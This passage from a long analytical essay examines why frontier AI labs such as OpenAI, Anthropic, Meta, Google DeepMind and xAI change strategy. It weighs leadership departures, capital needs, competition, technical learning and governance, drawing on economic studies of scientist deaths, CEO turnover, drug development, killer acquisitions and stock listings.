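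The statement did not commit Anthropic to slowing down. Its filing presents using AI to improve AI as the core of its business plan, and Mowshowitz reported that the company expects to lose to its rivals otherwise. Reaching a threshold that Anthropic created to mark a danger is therefore also progress towards its main commercial goal. Mowshowitz also found that Anthropic would not adopt most of the "Pacing the Frontier" proposals unless the whole industry did, although it would let outside evaluators work inside the company. METR's assessment suggests that such evaluators can correct a lab's account of itself, as long as the lab lets them publish what they find.

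### Jacob Coxon's resignation and the case for staying

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026. He warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026). His departure shows that staff can disagree even when a lab's founders stay. One resignation is weak evidence of how many colleagues shared his view, and Anthropic kept far more of its researchers than most rivals did.

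Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, shared much of Coxon's fear but reached a different decision. His personal estimate of the risk of extinction within a decade was above 10%, though he thought current models posed little danger. Someone who believes both could reasonably want to stay and work on the next models before they become dangerous.

On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published an essay titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. His appeal applied to Anthropic as well as to labs with a worse reputation for safety.

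The case for leaving is strongest if safety staff have little influence on what a lab does. In that case, their research makes the lab's products more reliable and easier to sell, and their presence reassures customers and regulators, but they don't change the lab's decisions about speed. People who leave can also speak more freely, as David Robinson did about OpenAI.

The case for staying depends on who would replace those who leave. If one careful researcher leaves a team of 100, the lab can hire another within months, perhaps someone less worried about safety. If 60 leave together, the lab cannot replace them quickly and may have to change its plans, as OpenAI's board did when about 700 employees threatened to go. Bengio's advice could therefore be right for a large group but wrong for someone who expects to leave alone. The people most likely to follow it are also those most worried about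 safety, so if they left a few at a time, the remaining staff would be less inclined to object.

Staff who remain can do things that outsiders cannot, such as testing models before release, noticing when a risk report is too optimistic, and helping groups like METR find the right evidence. This work achieves little if managers ignore the results, as OpenAI's Superalignment team found when it could not get the compute it needed. A researcher deciding whether to stay could ask how often her team has changed a launch and what happened the last time it asked for a delay.

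Anthropic's employees have another reason to stay. The Class E shares give them a vote on whether the founders can overrule the trust, and those who resign will presumably lose that vote.

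## What studies of other companies show about departures, closures and listings

Anthropic loosened its best-known safety promise even though its founders stayed. OpenAI kept releasing strong models despite losing most of its business executives. A few such cases cannot show how much a departure, closure or listing usually matters, because several things changed at once and there is no identical lab without those changes for comparison. Economists have studied similar events in medical research, drug development and technology companies, where they can compare hundreds or thousands of cases.

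Some of these studies use a natural experiment, an event that affects some people or companies and not others for reasons unrelated to what the researchers want to measure. A scientist's sudden death is a better natural experiment than a resignation, because she may resign when her project is already failing, while a fatal accident is no more likely then than at any other time. If her collaborators' output falls after her death, compared with that of similar scientists who lost no collaborator, her death probably caused the fall.

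### When a leading scientist dies suddenly

In *Superstar Extinction* (2008), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang applied this reasoning to American medical research. From about 10,000 elite life scientists, they identified 112 who died suddenly between 1979 and 2003 while still active in research. They followed 5,267 of the dead scientists' coauthors at US medical schools and matched nearly all of them with a similar researcher whose eminent coauthor had not died.

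The coauthors' output, weighted by how often other scientists cite the journals they published in, fell by about 8% relative to the matched group and did not recover. It fell by about 5% even when papers written with the dead scientist were excluded, so the loss went beyond their joint work. As a check, Azoulay and colleagues gave the comparison group false dates of death and found no effect. In an earlier draft based on 161 deaths, they estimated a fall of 5–10%.

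The evidence suggests that eminent scientists help colleagues more by supplying ideas than by helping them get money. Coauthors whose research topics were closest to the dead scientist's lost roughly a further 12%, while those at the same institution lost no more than others. Whether the scientist had sat on panels that review federal grant applications also made no clear difference.

These results would predict a modest but lasting loss when a research leader leaves an AI lab, mostly among people working on the same problem. In a group of 25, an 8% fall in output is equivalent to losing two more people. But most of the coauthors were not on the dead scientist's team. On average, a coauthor had last published with the scientist nine years before the death, and only 12% of coauthors worked at the same institution.

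Azoulay and colleagues cautioned that collaboration might work differently in fields that rely more on expensive equipment. More than half of the coauthors in their study had led a major federal grant of their own, whereas AI researchers depend on managers for processors. When OpenAI's Superalignment team lost Sutskever, it also lost its best advocate for compute, according to Kahn's sources. A researcher who leaves an AI lab can also take ideas to a competitor or start one, as Anthropic's founders did.

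The decline took three or four years to become statistically clear, perhaps because federal grants typically run for three to five years. xAI's improvement within five months of losing its last co-founder therefore does not rule out a slower decline. But an AI lab can release several generations of models in three or four years, and new staff and methods could hide such a decline before anyone measured it.

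A later study, *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* by Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, found mixed effects when a field lost its leader. It examined the research areas of 452 life scientists who died early. The scientists' collaborators published much less in those areas afterwards, but other researchers published 8.6% more on average. These newcomers' papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited.

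A dominant leader's exit might likewise make room for other approaches at an AI lab. However, a university scientist with her own grant can enter a new field without asking its leading figures, while researchers at a lab need processors, which the remaining managers allocate. If those managers share the former leader's views, new approaches are more likely to come from another company.

### New chief executives and old projects

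Retirement at 65 is a weaker natural experiment than a sudden death. A chief executive's age largely determines when they retire, but the board may choose a successor because it wants a change of direction.

Weisbach (1995), in *CEO Turnover and the Firm's Investment Decisions*, found that when a company's management changed, it became more likely to sell a recently acquired division at a loss, or to sell one that the press considered unprofitable. The probability rose by about as much after an apparent retirement at 65 as after a resignation, so bad acquisitions that forced the old chief executive out cannot fully explain the pattern. One plausible reason is that admitting an acquisition failed embarrasses the executive who made it but not a successor.

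In *CEO Investment Cycles*, Pan, Wang and Weisbach found that companies in a large sample of listed US firms invested less during a chief executive's first three years than afterwards. The investment rate was about 6–8 percentage points lower in those early years, whether the previous chief had performed poorly or left for other reasons. The companies also sold or closed more of their operations early in a chief's tenure, according to a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research.

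A new head of an AI lab should therefore be more likely to end a predecessor's weak projects, even after a friendly handover. Meta partly fits this pattern because Wang's new division abandoned Behemoth, the previous team's largest model. But Meta then increased its AI spending, and Zuckerberg, who controlled the budget, stayed in charge. OpenAI closed Sora without changing its chief executive, who had compared Sora's launch to ChatGPT's.

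Founders with voting control can stay in the top job for decades, so these studies may be more relevant to the heads of research and products who work under them, though neither study measured such people. Weisbach also looked at acquired businesses that a company could sell and that would then continue under another owner. A research team that loses its processors usually has no buyer.

### Which companies abandon weak projects

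A leader who stays can end a failing project, but has less reason to do so if the company has no other projects. In *Organizational Scope and Investment*, Guedj and Scharfstein (2004) followed 235 cancer drugs that listed companies began testing on patients between 1990 and 2002. Phase I trials mainly test safety on a few dozen people, Phase II trials also test whether the drug works, and Phase III trials can include thousands of patients. The young companies in the study had annual revenue of no more than $30 million and usually only one or two drugs in development.

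| Type of company | Drugs in Phase I | Reached Phase II within two years | Of those, reached Phase III within three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established | 139 | 63 (45.3%) | 22 (34.9%) |
| Young, with less than $30 million in cash | 55 | 28 (50.9%) | 7 (25.0%) |
| Young, with more cash | 41 | 31 (75.6%) | 1 (3.2%) |

Young companies with plenty of cash moved 31 drugs, three-quarters of their total, into Phase II, but only one advanced beyond it. Tumours shrank in about 4% of these companies' Phase II patients, compared with 12% at established companies. Guedj and Scharfstein concluded that managers kept developing weak drugs because they might lose their jobs, or the value of their specialised knowledge, if the company's only drug failed. An executive at a company with many drugs could move the money to a better one.

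Young companies' drugs were no more novel than established companies', and those that reached the market earned an average of $12.7 million in their first year, against $99.7 million for established companies' drugs. Both findings count against another possible explanation, that young companies were taking sensible gambles on drugs that would earn more if they worked. An alliance with a large drug company did not make young companies much more selective.

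The study's most striking figure comes from only 31 drugs. The study also compares different kinds of company rather than using a natural experiment, so established companies may have had better drugs to choose from. *A Breath of Fresh Air?*, an analysis of more than 3,000 drug projects from 1980 to 1994, addresses this second problem by modelling how companies decide which compounds to test. Those decisions depend on expected profits as well as scientific promise, so a drug's progress is an imperfect measure of its quality.

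Safe Superintelligence has plenty of money, one main research programme and no product, which makes it the AI company most like the cash-rich young drug companies in the study. Going by the study, such a company would be slow to give up if its approach failed. Larger labs would drop weak projects sooner, and OpenAI's closure of Sora is consistent with that.

However, even the largest labs depend heavily on one main language model. They may close a side project such as a video app as readily as an established drug company ends one of its projects, but they may be as reluctant as a one-drug company to question or change the method behind almost all their products.

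Founders of AI start-ups may have less to fear from giving up than managers of small drug companies did. When Inflection and Adept stopped building leading models, their chief executives had already secured jobs at Microsoft and Amazon. AI labs also get some results faster. A lab can test a new model within days of training it, while the cancer drugs that advanced took about two years on average to move from one phase to the next. Faster results make it harder to defend a poor model, but they are less useful for judging an idea that might need years of work.

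### When a buyer drops what it bought

A company may also end a promising project because it threatens a product the company already sells. In 2013 the drug company Questcor bought the US rights to Synacthen, which could have competed with a drug on which Questcor had a monopoly, and did not develop it. In *Killer Acquisitions*, Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021) use that term for purchases made to end a competing project.

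To see how common this was, the researchers tracked more than 16,000 drug projects from over 4,000 companies for about 25 years. They counted a purchase as overlapping if the buyer already had or was developing a drug that treated the same kind of illness in the same way. In any given year, development was 23.4% less likely to continue on these drugs than on drugs bought by companies without an overlap. If a drug without an overlap had a 20% chance of further work in a particular year, an overlapping one would have had about a 15% chance.

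Cunningham and colleagues found no difference in development before the purchases, which suggests that overlapping buyers had not simply chosen weaker drugs. The effect was concentrated in markets with little competition, where a monopolist has most to lose. Overlapping deals were also unusually common just below the value at which companies had to notify US competition authorities. The researchers estimated that 5.3–7.4% of the acquisitions in their sample were killer acquisitions.

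Cunningham and colleagues also considered whether the buyers wanted the staff. Only 22% of the inventors eventually worked for the buyer, and those who did were no more productive afterwards. The evidence they cite on acquisitions in general is mixed, with two studies in which mergers reduced innovation and another in which companies innovated more after a multinational bought them.

The licence-and-hire deals of 2024 also avoided a wait for merger approval. But a buyer that only wanted to stop a competitor would have had little reason to hire most of the competitor's staff, as Microsoft did, or continue some of its work, as Amazon did.

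Frontier labs compete closely, so one that shelved a good acquired model would mostly help its rivals. Such deals are therefore less attractive than the small number of labs, compared with drug companies, might suggest. An AI buyer has a simpler reason to stop an acquired model programme. Training two general-purpose models uses many more processors than training one, so the programme may end even if the buyer values everything the team knows. That knowledge is hard to trace once it becomes part of a larger model, whereas a drug remains the same compound under any owner.

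### How a stock-market listing changes research

Comparing a company before and after it lists its shares is misleading. Companies often list soon after a breakthrough, and their next ideas would probably be less impressive even if they stayed private. Comparing listed companies with companies that withdrew a planned listing is better, but some of these may have withdrawn because their research was in trouble.

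Bernstein (2015), in *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, used movements in the Nasdaq index to avoid both problems. After a US company files to list, it spends weeks finding investors and can still withdraw. Suppose two similar software companies file in the same year, one in February and one in April. The market rises in the spring, so the February company lists, but the market then falls and the April company withdraws. The fall helped determine which company listed but had nothing to do with the quality of either company's research. If the companies in many such pairs later differ in their patents, the listing is the likely cause.

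Many such withdrawals happened during the dot-com crash. Almost a third of the listings that companies abandoned between 1985 and 2003 were in 2000, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2013). To check whether share prices might have affected research in some other way, Bernstein also tested Nasdaq movements outside the filing period. They had no effect on companies' later patents, which supports his method.

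Listing reduced the novelty of a company's own inventions, measured by how often later patents cited them, by about 40% over the five years after it filed to go public. The number of patents did not change. Important inventors became more likely to leave, and those who stayed produced less influential work. Listed companies also attracted new inventors and bought other companies, whose patents made up almost a third of the listed companies' total. Bernstein concluded that listing leads a company to choose safer projects of its own and to buy new technology from others.

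Novelty may fall because managers fear that investors will punish a failed experiment, because inventors work less hard or leave once they can sell their shares, or because a company with new money concentrates on selling what it has. In an earlier draft, Bernstein (2011) found evidence for the first explanation. Novelty fell less, and inventors were less likely to leave, when the chief executive also chaired the board and so had a more secure job. The overall fall in that draft was 50%, so the published figure of 40% is best treated as approximate.

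Other studies broadly support the result but differ on the cause. *Innovation Strategy of Private Firms* reports that from 1997 to 2008, listed companies' patents relied more on existing knowledge, while private companies' patents were more exploratory. Vikas Aggarwal and David Hsu studied biotechnology start-ups and found that public scrutiny mattered more than the departure of key people, according to the business school magazine Knowledge at Wharton.

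The American Marketing Association's *Innovation Imprinting* (2022) describes companies that avoided the slump in innovation after listing by committing to innovation before they listed. These commitments built habits inside the company and attracted investors more patient with risky work. But the companies that make such commitments may be the ones most determined to keep innovating anyway.

If Anthropic followed the pattern in these studies after a listing, more senior researchers would leave, and the company would make more acquisitions and pursue fewer unusual projects. The founders' voting control should weaken the pressure from investors, since it protects them far more than chairing the board protects an ordinary chief executive, but it would not stop employees from selling their shares and leaving. Some of these departures could also come before a listing, because private labs such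 as OpenAI already let staff sell shares in tender offers.

Bernstein's estimate applies most directly to companies that would withdraw their listing if the market fell. Anthropic went ahead with its listing in a falling market, so it was probably not one of them. Comparing it with OpenAI, which has delayed its own listing, would not isolate the effect of listing, because OpenAI also had slower growth and new executives. Patents are a poor measure of an AI lab's originality, since a lab may keep its best methods secret. Many other things will also have changed at both companies by 2031, because five years is a long time in AI.

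A listing can affect research long after the first day of trading. *The Real Effects of Equity Markets on Innovation* (Mace, 2022) found that short-term market falls caused listed drug companies to abandon drugs in early development. An AI lab might cut its most speculative research after a fall in its share price. Anthropic's founders could refuse to make such cuts, because shareholders cannot outvote them. But they would find it harder to protect that research if they needed to sell more shares to pay for processors, or if employees left because their shares had lost value.

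## Competing explanations of why labs change direction

Studies of other industries can estimate how much a leader's departure or a stock market listing usually matters, but they can't show why a particular AI lab changed direction. The usual explanations are the leaders' aims and judgement, the need for capital, competition, research results, and the design of the lab's governance. Each fits some of the evidence but accounts poorly for at least one case.

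### Leaders' aims and judgement

The simplest explanation is that a lab does what its leaders want. Hambrick and Mason (1984) argued in *Upper Echelons* that the backgrounds of a company's top managers partly predict its strategy and performance. According to Newcastle University's *Upper Echelons Theory*, executives face more information than anyone can absorb, so they rely on their experience and values to decide what to notice and how to interpret it. Two chief executives who read the same report about a rival's new model could therefore respond in opposite ways. Other scholars think a company's habits and surroundings limit it so much that its managers make little difference.

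If the theory is right, a new chief executive should make more changes than a long-serving one, who is more attached to existing plans. The whole top team should also be a better guide to strategy than the chief executive alone. But managers can shape a company only if they have enough freedom to act. Researchers found that top teams influenced strategic change more in the computer industry than in natural gas, so the theory should apply well to AI labs.

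The theory can explain an apparent counterexample at Google DeepMind. Hassabis publicly defended the end of Google's weapons pledge although he had once wanted a binding ban, but he had limited freedom, and Google's owners and chief executive had more.

Anthropic is harder for the theory to explain. The lab had no parent company and its founders had run it since 2021, yet they twice loosened their own promise to pause. A supporter of the theory could say that the founders kept the same aims and changed only their view of how to achieve them, but something must have changed that view, and the main reason the founders gave was competition.

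### The need for capital

OpenAI's founders concluded in 2017 that donations could not pay for AGI, and the company has explained its changes of structure this way ever since. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (*Harvard Law Review*, 2025) argues that both OpenAI and Anthropic will probably drift towards maximising profit, whatever their founders intended.

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use the term "amoral drift" for the tendency of listed companies to drop their social commitments over time. Suppose a bidder offers $110 for shares that trade at $100 and plans to raise profits by polluting a river. A shareholder with one share would give up $30 to save the river, but has only a one-in-a-million chance of deciding whether the bid succeeds. Refusing to sell is worth $0.00003 to her and could cost her $10, so she sells. Directors who expect this may start polluting before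 any bidder appears, to keep control of the company.

OpenAI and Anthropic limited their shareholders' power, but they also gave shares to employees and suppliers. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* calls them "superstakeholders" because they want profit as much as any shareholder does and can also cripple a lab by withdrawing their labour or processors. Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralysed if Microsoft cut off access to its servers. Employees can also gain a lot from growth. OpenAI's valuation rose from $29 billion to $80 billion in about a year, so an employee's $1 million stake would have grown to about $2.8 million. Ordinary employees might oppose a risky strategy for fear of losing their jobs, but skilled AI developers can easily find new ones.

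The article interprets Altman's return in 2023 as a victory for superstakeholders, though it says it "can only speculate". But shares were probably only one reason staff signed the letter demanding his return, and employees of large technology companies do not always favour profit. Hundreds of people at Google, many of whom probably owned its shares, opposed the Pentagon deal. One contract would hardly affect Google's share price, whereas Altman's dismissal could have made OpenAI's shares worthless. It is therefore more convincing to claim only that employees defend profit when a decision threatens much of their wealth.

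A lab could try to pay people in ways that avoid this effect. It could award shares only if it meets its safety goals, but such awards usually pay out after about three years, and some dangers might take much longer to appear. It could also borrow from socially minded investors on terms that require repayment only if it misses those goals. If a lab borrowed $1 billion this way and then abandoned its safety goals, it would owe $1 billion, so its shareholders would have a reason to object. But finding enough lenders would be difficult. The donations OpenAI received from 2016 to 2020 would have covered about 0.4% of its reported costs in 2025.

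Meta fits this explanation worst. It pays for AI research mainly from advertising, and no investor can outvote Zuckerberg, yet it replaced its research leaders and retreated from open release within about a year. Zuckerberg may have wanted a better return on Meta's spending, but that is different from needing outside money. Investors also don't always demand products, as Safe Superintelligence's fundraising shows.

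### How funders and founders get their way

Weiss (2026), in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, describes how venture capitalists invest in stages, so that a start-up must ask for more money as its cash runs out. If its existing investors refuse, others may take that as a sign of trouble and refuse too. Suppliers of processors and training data have similar influence. Founders can threaten to quit, which could leave investors with a company worth little.

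Weiss uses an example to show how such pressure can affect even a well-meaning leader. A start-up has a product whose value to society, counting its benefits and risks, is V. A safety feature would add 10 to that value but make the product less profitable. The start-up's only investor threatens to withdraw all funding, which would close the company, unless it releases the product immediately without the feature. If the company closes, the value to society is zero.

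If V is −15, the product would be harmful even with the feature, so the person in charge never releases it and the threat changes nothing. If V is −5, she would have added the feature and released a product worth 5, but under the threat she lets the company close and society loses that benefit. If V is 5, she would have released a product worth 15, but under the threat she releases the less safe version, because 5 is better than nothing, and society loses 10. The threat does the most damage when the product is useful enough to release without the feature. Only someone who refused every avoidable risk would resist the threat, and she would also deprive people of useful products.

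A competitor makes the threat stronger. Suppose a rival would fill the gap with a product worth −8 if the start-up closed. If V is −5, the person in charge would now release her own harmful product, because the rival's would be worse.

The example assumes that the investor would carry out the threat and that nobody else would fund the company. An investor who closes a start-up also loses her own stake, so she may be bluffing. A lab with Anthropic's cash reserves could refuse. Weiss does not claim to have shown that investors changed any particular decision at OpenAI or Anthropic, and considers two companies too small a sample for general conclusions.

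Weiss also doubts that OpenAI's old profit cap could restrain its most important investors. Deals involving corporate investors accounted for 89.7% of the capital invested in generative AI start-ups in 2023. In a survey of 79 corporate venture funds, only 11% put financial returns ahead of strategic aims such as early access to technology. A cap on Microsoft's returns would have done little to reduce its interest in selling cloud computing or using OpenAI's models in its own products.

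### Competition

Anthropic gave competition as its main reason for weakening the promise to pause, and Altman's code red memo was also a response to competition. Musk reportedly gave the same reason for buying Cursor. *Not ‘Used to Losing’* (Pearl, 2026) summarised a report by The Information, based on five unnamed insiders, that Musk told Cursor's staff that xAI had "fallen behind" and that he was not used to losing.

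According to the competitive explanation, a lab that slows down alone loses customers, researchers and influence, while the technology advances almost as fast without it. If so, labs would change direction soon after a rival succeeds, and become more alike. For example, OpenAI and xAI both prioritized coding tools after Anthropic's Claude Code became popular.

Labs that fall behind can recover, however, as Google DeepMind and xAI did in 2026. Both had wealthy owners who could pay for another attempt. A lab that depends on outside investors might not get one, so the danger of slowing down depends partly on how the lab is funded.

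xAI also did something that the competitive explanation would not predict. A company that thought falling behind would be disastrous should keep its processors for itself, but SpaceX rents computing capacity to Anthropic and Google. DoNews' *xAI* put the number of graphics processors it shared with Anthropic at more than 220,000. In November, IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat* (2026) reported that Musk had renamed the chat "Sell Compute Because We Can't Compete". The new name, if the report is right, was probably meant to shame the engineers into working harder. Even so, the company was earning money by helping its rivals to train or run their models.

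### Technical learning

Labs also end projects because they learn that another method works better. Zaremba gave this reason for ending OpenAI's first robotics programme, and Pachocki gave a similar one for preferring OpenAI's existing approach to Tworek's. If this explanation is correct, labs with different owners should abandon the same unpromising methods and return to them if the technology improves. OpenAI did return to robotics once better video models existed.

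Video generation is a more recent example. OpenAI closed Sora in March 2026. In November SpaceX laid off about 60 people, most of the team behind its image and video tool, according to The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*. Both companies may have learned that video was a poor use of their processors. But both wanted more revenue from coding, so they could have made the cuts for technical or commercial reasons.

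OpenAI's Superalignment team is the clearest exception to the view that labs change direction because of what they learn. It never received enough compute for its more ambitious experiments, so no result could have shown that its plan had failed. Tworek's work on continual learning ended similarly. An experienced scientist may correctly predict that an idea will not work, but that is a judgement, and a decision counts as learning only if it follows from an experiment, at the lab or elsewhere.

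### Badly designed governance

Critics of the labs' governance disagree about what is wrong with it. Public Citizen thinks OpenAI's nonprofit is too weak to restrain the company, while Fried and Reiter worry that guardians may do too much. Weiss thinks a lab's legal form matters less than who controls its money, processors and expertise. In a summary of his research, he suggests that structures such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's may publicize a commitment to safety better than they enforce it.

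Weiss also argues that independent directors can make different mistakes than founders do. Directors without shares have less reason to ignore a danger, but they usually understand the technology less well. Anyone can see that losing control of an AI system that selects missile targets would be catastrophic, but judging how likely that is takes technical skill. Software that chooses music is easier to understand, and the people who built it may be the ones who fail to notice that it narrows listeners' tastes. Moving power from founders to outsiders could therefore make one lab safer and another less safe.

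If governance drives changes of direction, labs whose overseers can block a change should change least. The best evidence is OpenAI's restructuring, where two attorneys general made the company keep its nonprofit in control. xAI had much weaker protection. Gadinis (2026) notes that it began as a Nevada benefit corporation and became an ordinary corporation after about a year. Neither form is known to have given anyone the power to overrule Musk.

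This explanation does not account well for timing, most obviously at Meta. Zuckerberg controlled the votes both when he championed open release in 2024 and when he began to retreat from it in 2025. Because the rules stayed the same, they can explain why nobody could stop him but not why he changed his mind that year.

### Five labs compared

If leadership turnover causes labs to change strategy, labs that kept their leaders should not have changed direction. The table compares the five best-known labs from 2023 to early December 2026.

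| Lab | Form of control | Did the top leader stay? | Did senior staff stay? | What changed in direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A nonprofit appoints the company's directors | Yes, apart from five days in 2023 | No, most safety leaders and many business executives left | Ended the profit cap, dissolved safety teams, closed Sora and concentrated on ChatGPT, coding and business products |
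| Anthropic | A trust elects most directors, and the founders hold 50.1% of the general vote | Yes | Yes, all seven founders stayed | Loosened its promise to pause and listed its shares |
| Google DeepMind | A division of Alphabet, whose co-founders hold most of the votes | Until August 2026 | Partly, with several prominent departures in 2026 | Moved from open research towards Gemini, while Google dropped its weapons pledge |
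| Meta | A division of a company in which Zuckerberg holds most of the votes | Zuckerberg stayed but put Wang in charge of AI | No, LeCun and most of the first Llama model's creators left | Abandoned Behemoth and released its next main model without publishing the weights |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX since February 2026 | Yes, Musk stayed | No, all 11 of his co-founders left | Rebuilt its models around coding, cut its video team and rented processors to rivals |

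Labs have changed direction without changing leaders. Altman, Dario Amodei, Zuckerberg and Musk still run their companies, and DeepMind had turned towards products before Hassabis stepped down. Anthropic changed direction while also keeping its senior staff.

Leadership turnover could still affect research programmes more than promises. Anthropic changed a safety commitment but has trained large language models throughout. However, DeepMind and OpenAI both dropped research without losing the person who had led it. DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team while Hassabis was in charge, and Zaremba stayed at OpenAI after he ended its robotics programme.

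Leaders may still have mattered in these cases. Another owner might have given the Llama team a second chance, and another chief executive might have kept Sora. Leaders can change a company's direction without leaving it, and a comparison based on turnover does not capture that influence. Upper echelons theory also holds that the whole top team matters, so its proponents can cite the new managers at OpenAI, Meta and xAI, although they cannot make the same argument about Anthropic.

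The table also cannot show whether turnover makes a change of direction more likely, because all five labs changed direction. Answering that would require data on labs that did not, including some with high turnover and some with low.

At some labs, the change in strategy came before the departures. *OpenAI乱套了，11员大将集体跑路* (2026), a Chinese article by 智东西 on OpenAI's executive exits, counted at least 11 between April and mid-July and described them as more a result than a starting point. By then OpenAI had already scaled back or closed side projects in video, hardware and science. Simo played an important part in those cuts before leaving because of illness. Сизов also linked some exits to a reorganisation that stemmed from Altman's wish to cut expensive side projects.

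The order of departures and cuts is less clear at xAI. Musk reorganised the lab in February 2026 into four teams, for Grok, coding, image generation and Macrohard, according to DoNews. He reportedly paused Macrohard a month later, around the time its leader left. The cuts to the image and video team came in November, long after the last co-founder left. Musk ran xAI both when he made these two areas priorities and when the company cut them back.

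### Where the explanations can be separated

OpenAI's restructuring is the best available test of these explanations, because only part of the plan succeeded. In December 2024 the company wanted to end both the profit cap and the nonprofit's control. Altman stayed in charge, competition stayed intense and the company still needed money. Investors got the cap removed, but the attorneys general preserved the nonprofit's control. The need for capital explains why OpenAI wanted these changes, but not why it achieved only one of them, which was due to legal supervision. The leaders' wishes cannot explain the difference, because they had proposed both changes.

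Anthropic's listing may provide another test of these explanations, because it added to the company's already large cash reserves. If a shortage of capital weakened Anthropic's promise to pause, the company should now be more willing to restore a strict version. If competition was the cause, the money should make little difference until rivals slow down or accept similar limits. If Anthropic strengthened the promise after a more demanding trustee was appointed, and rivals had not changed, that would suggest that governance mattered. The listing was only a few weeks ago, so it is too early to judge.

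In many other cases the causes are too closely connected to separate. When a rival trains a much larger model, a lab needs more money to compete. Its funders can then influence who runs the lab, as Microsoft and Thrive Capital tried to do when they pressed for Altman's return, and how it is governed, as SoftBank did when it made funding conditional on removing the profit cap. Explanations that blame the leaders, the investors or the weak structure could therefore be describing different stages of the same process.

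Even a complete record would not always show how much each cause contributed. A lab might close its video project because a rival has taken its coding customers, it cannot buy more processors, and its chief executive cares more about coding than video. If changing any one of these would have saved the project, it makes no sense to assign 40% of the blame to competition and 30% to money. The closure of Sora may have been like this.

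### The bias of famous cases

Most of what outsiders know about AI labs comes from crises, and a crisis attracts more attention when a well-known person leaves. Suppose labs close 100 projects, and the leader departs in 20 of these cases. If reporters found out about 75% of the closures with a departure but only 10% of the others, the public record would contain 15 closures with a departure and eight without. Readers would think that about 65% of closures involved a departing leader, when only 20% did. OpenAI's robotics closure stayed out of the news for nine months, partly because the man who ended the programme did not leave.

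Successful governance may also go unnoticed. If a director privately persuades a chief executive to delay a dangerous model, people outside the company may never hear of it. Ben & Jerry's became an example of failed governance because of one public dispute, after two decades of private settlements that attracted little notice. Studying only public disputes would make guardians look weaker and more disruptive than they usually are.

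The choice of labs creates another bias. All five in the table found enough money to stay near the frontier, while Adept and Inflection stopped building leading models. A lab that refused investors' terms might have run out of cash and never appeared in such a comparison. Labs whose leaders were already willing to accept those terms may have been more likely to survive, so it would be wrong to conclude from the survivors that capital had changed their leaders' aims. Scholars who stress a company's surroundings over its managers have long made this kind of argument about other industries.

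A better study would list every research team and public commitment at the labs on a particular date, including the obscure ones, and follow each for several years. The study of cancer drugs used this approach. Researchers could already do this for AI labs' published commitments by comparing old and new versions of safety policies. To track research teams, they would need internal records of staff and compute, which the labs keep private.
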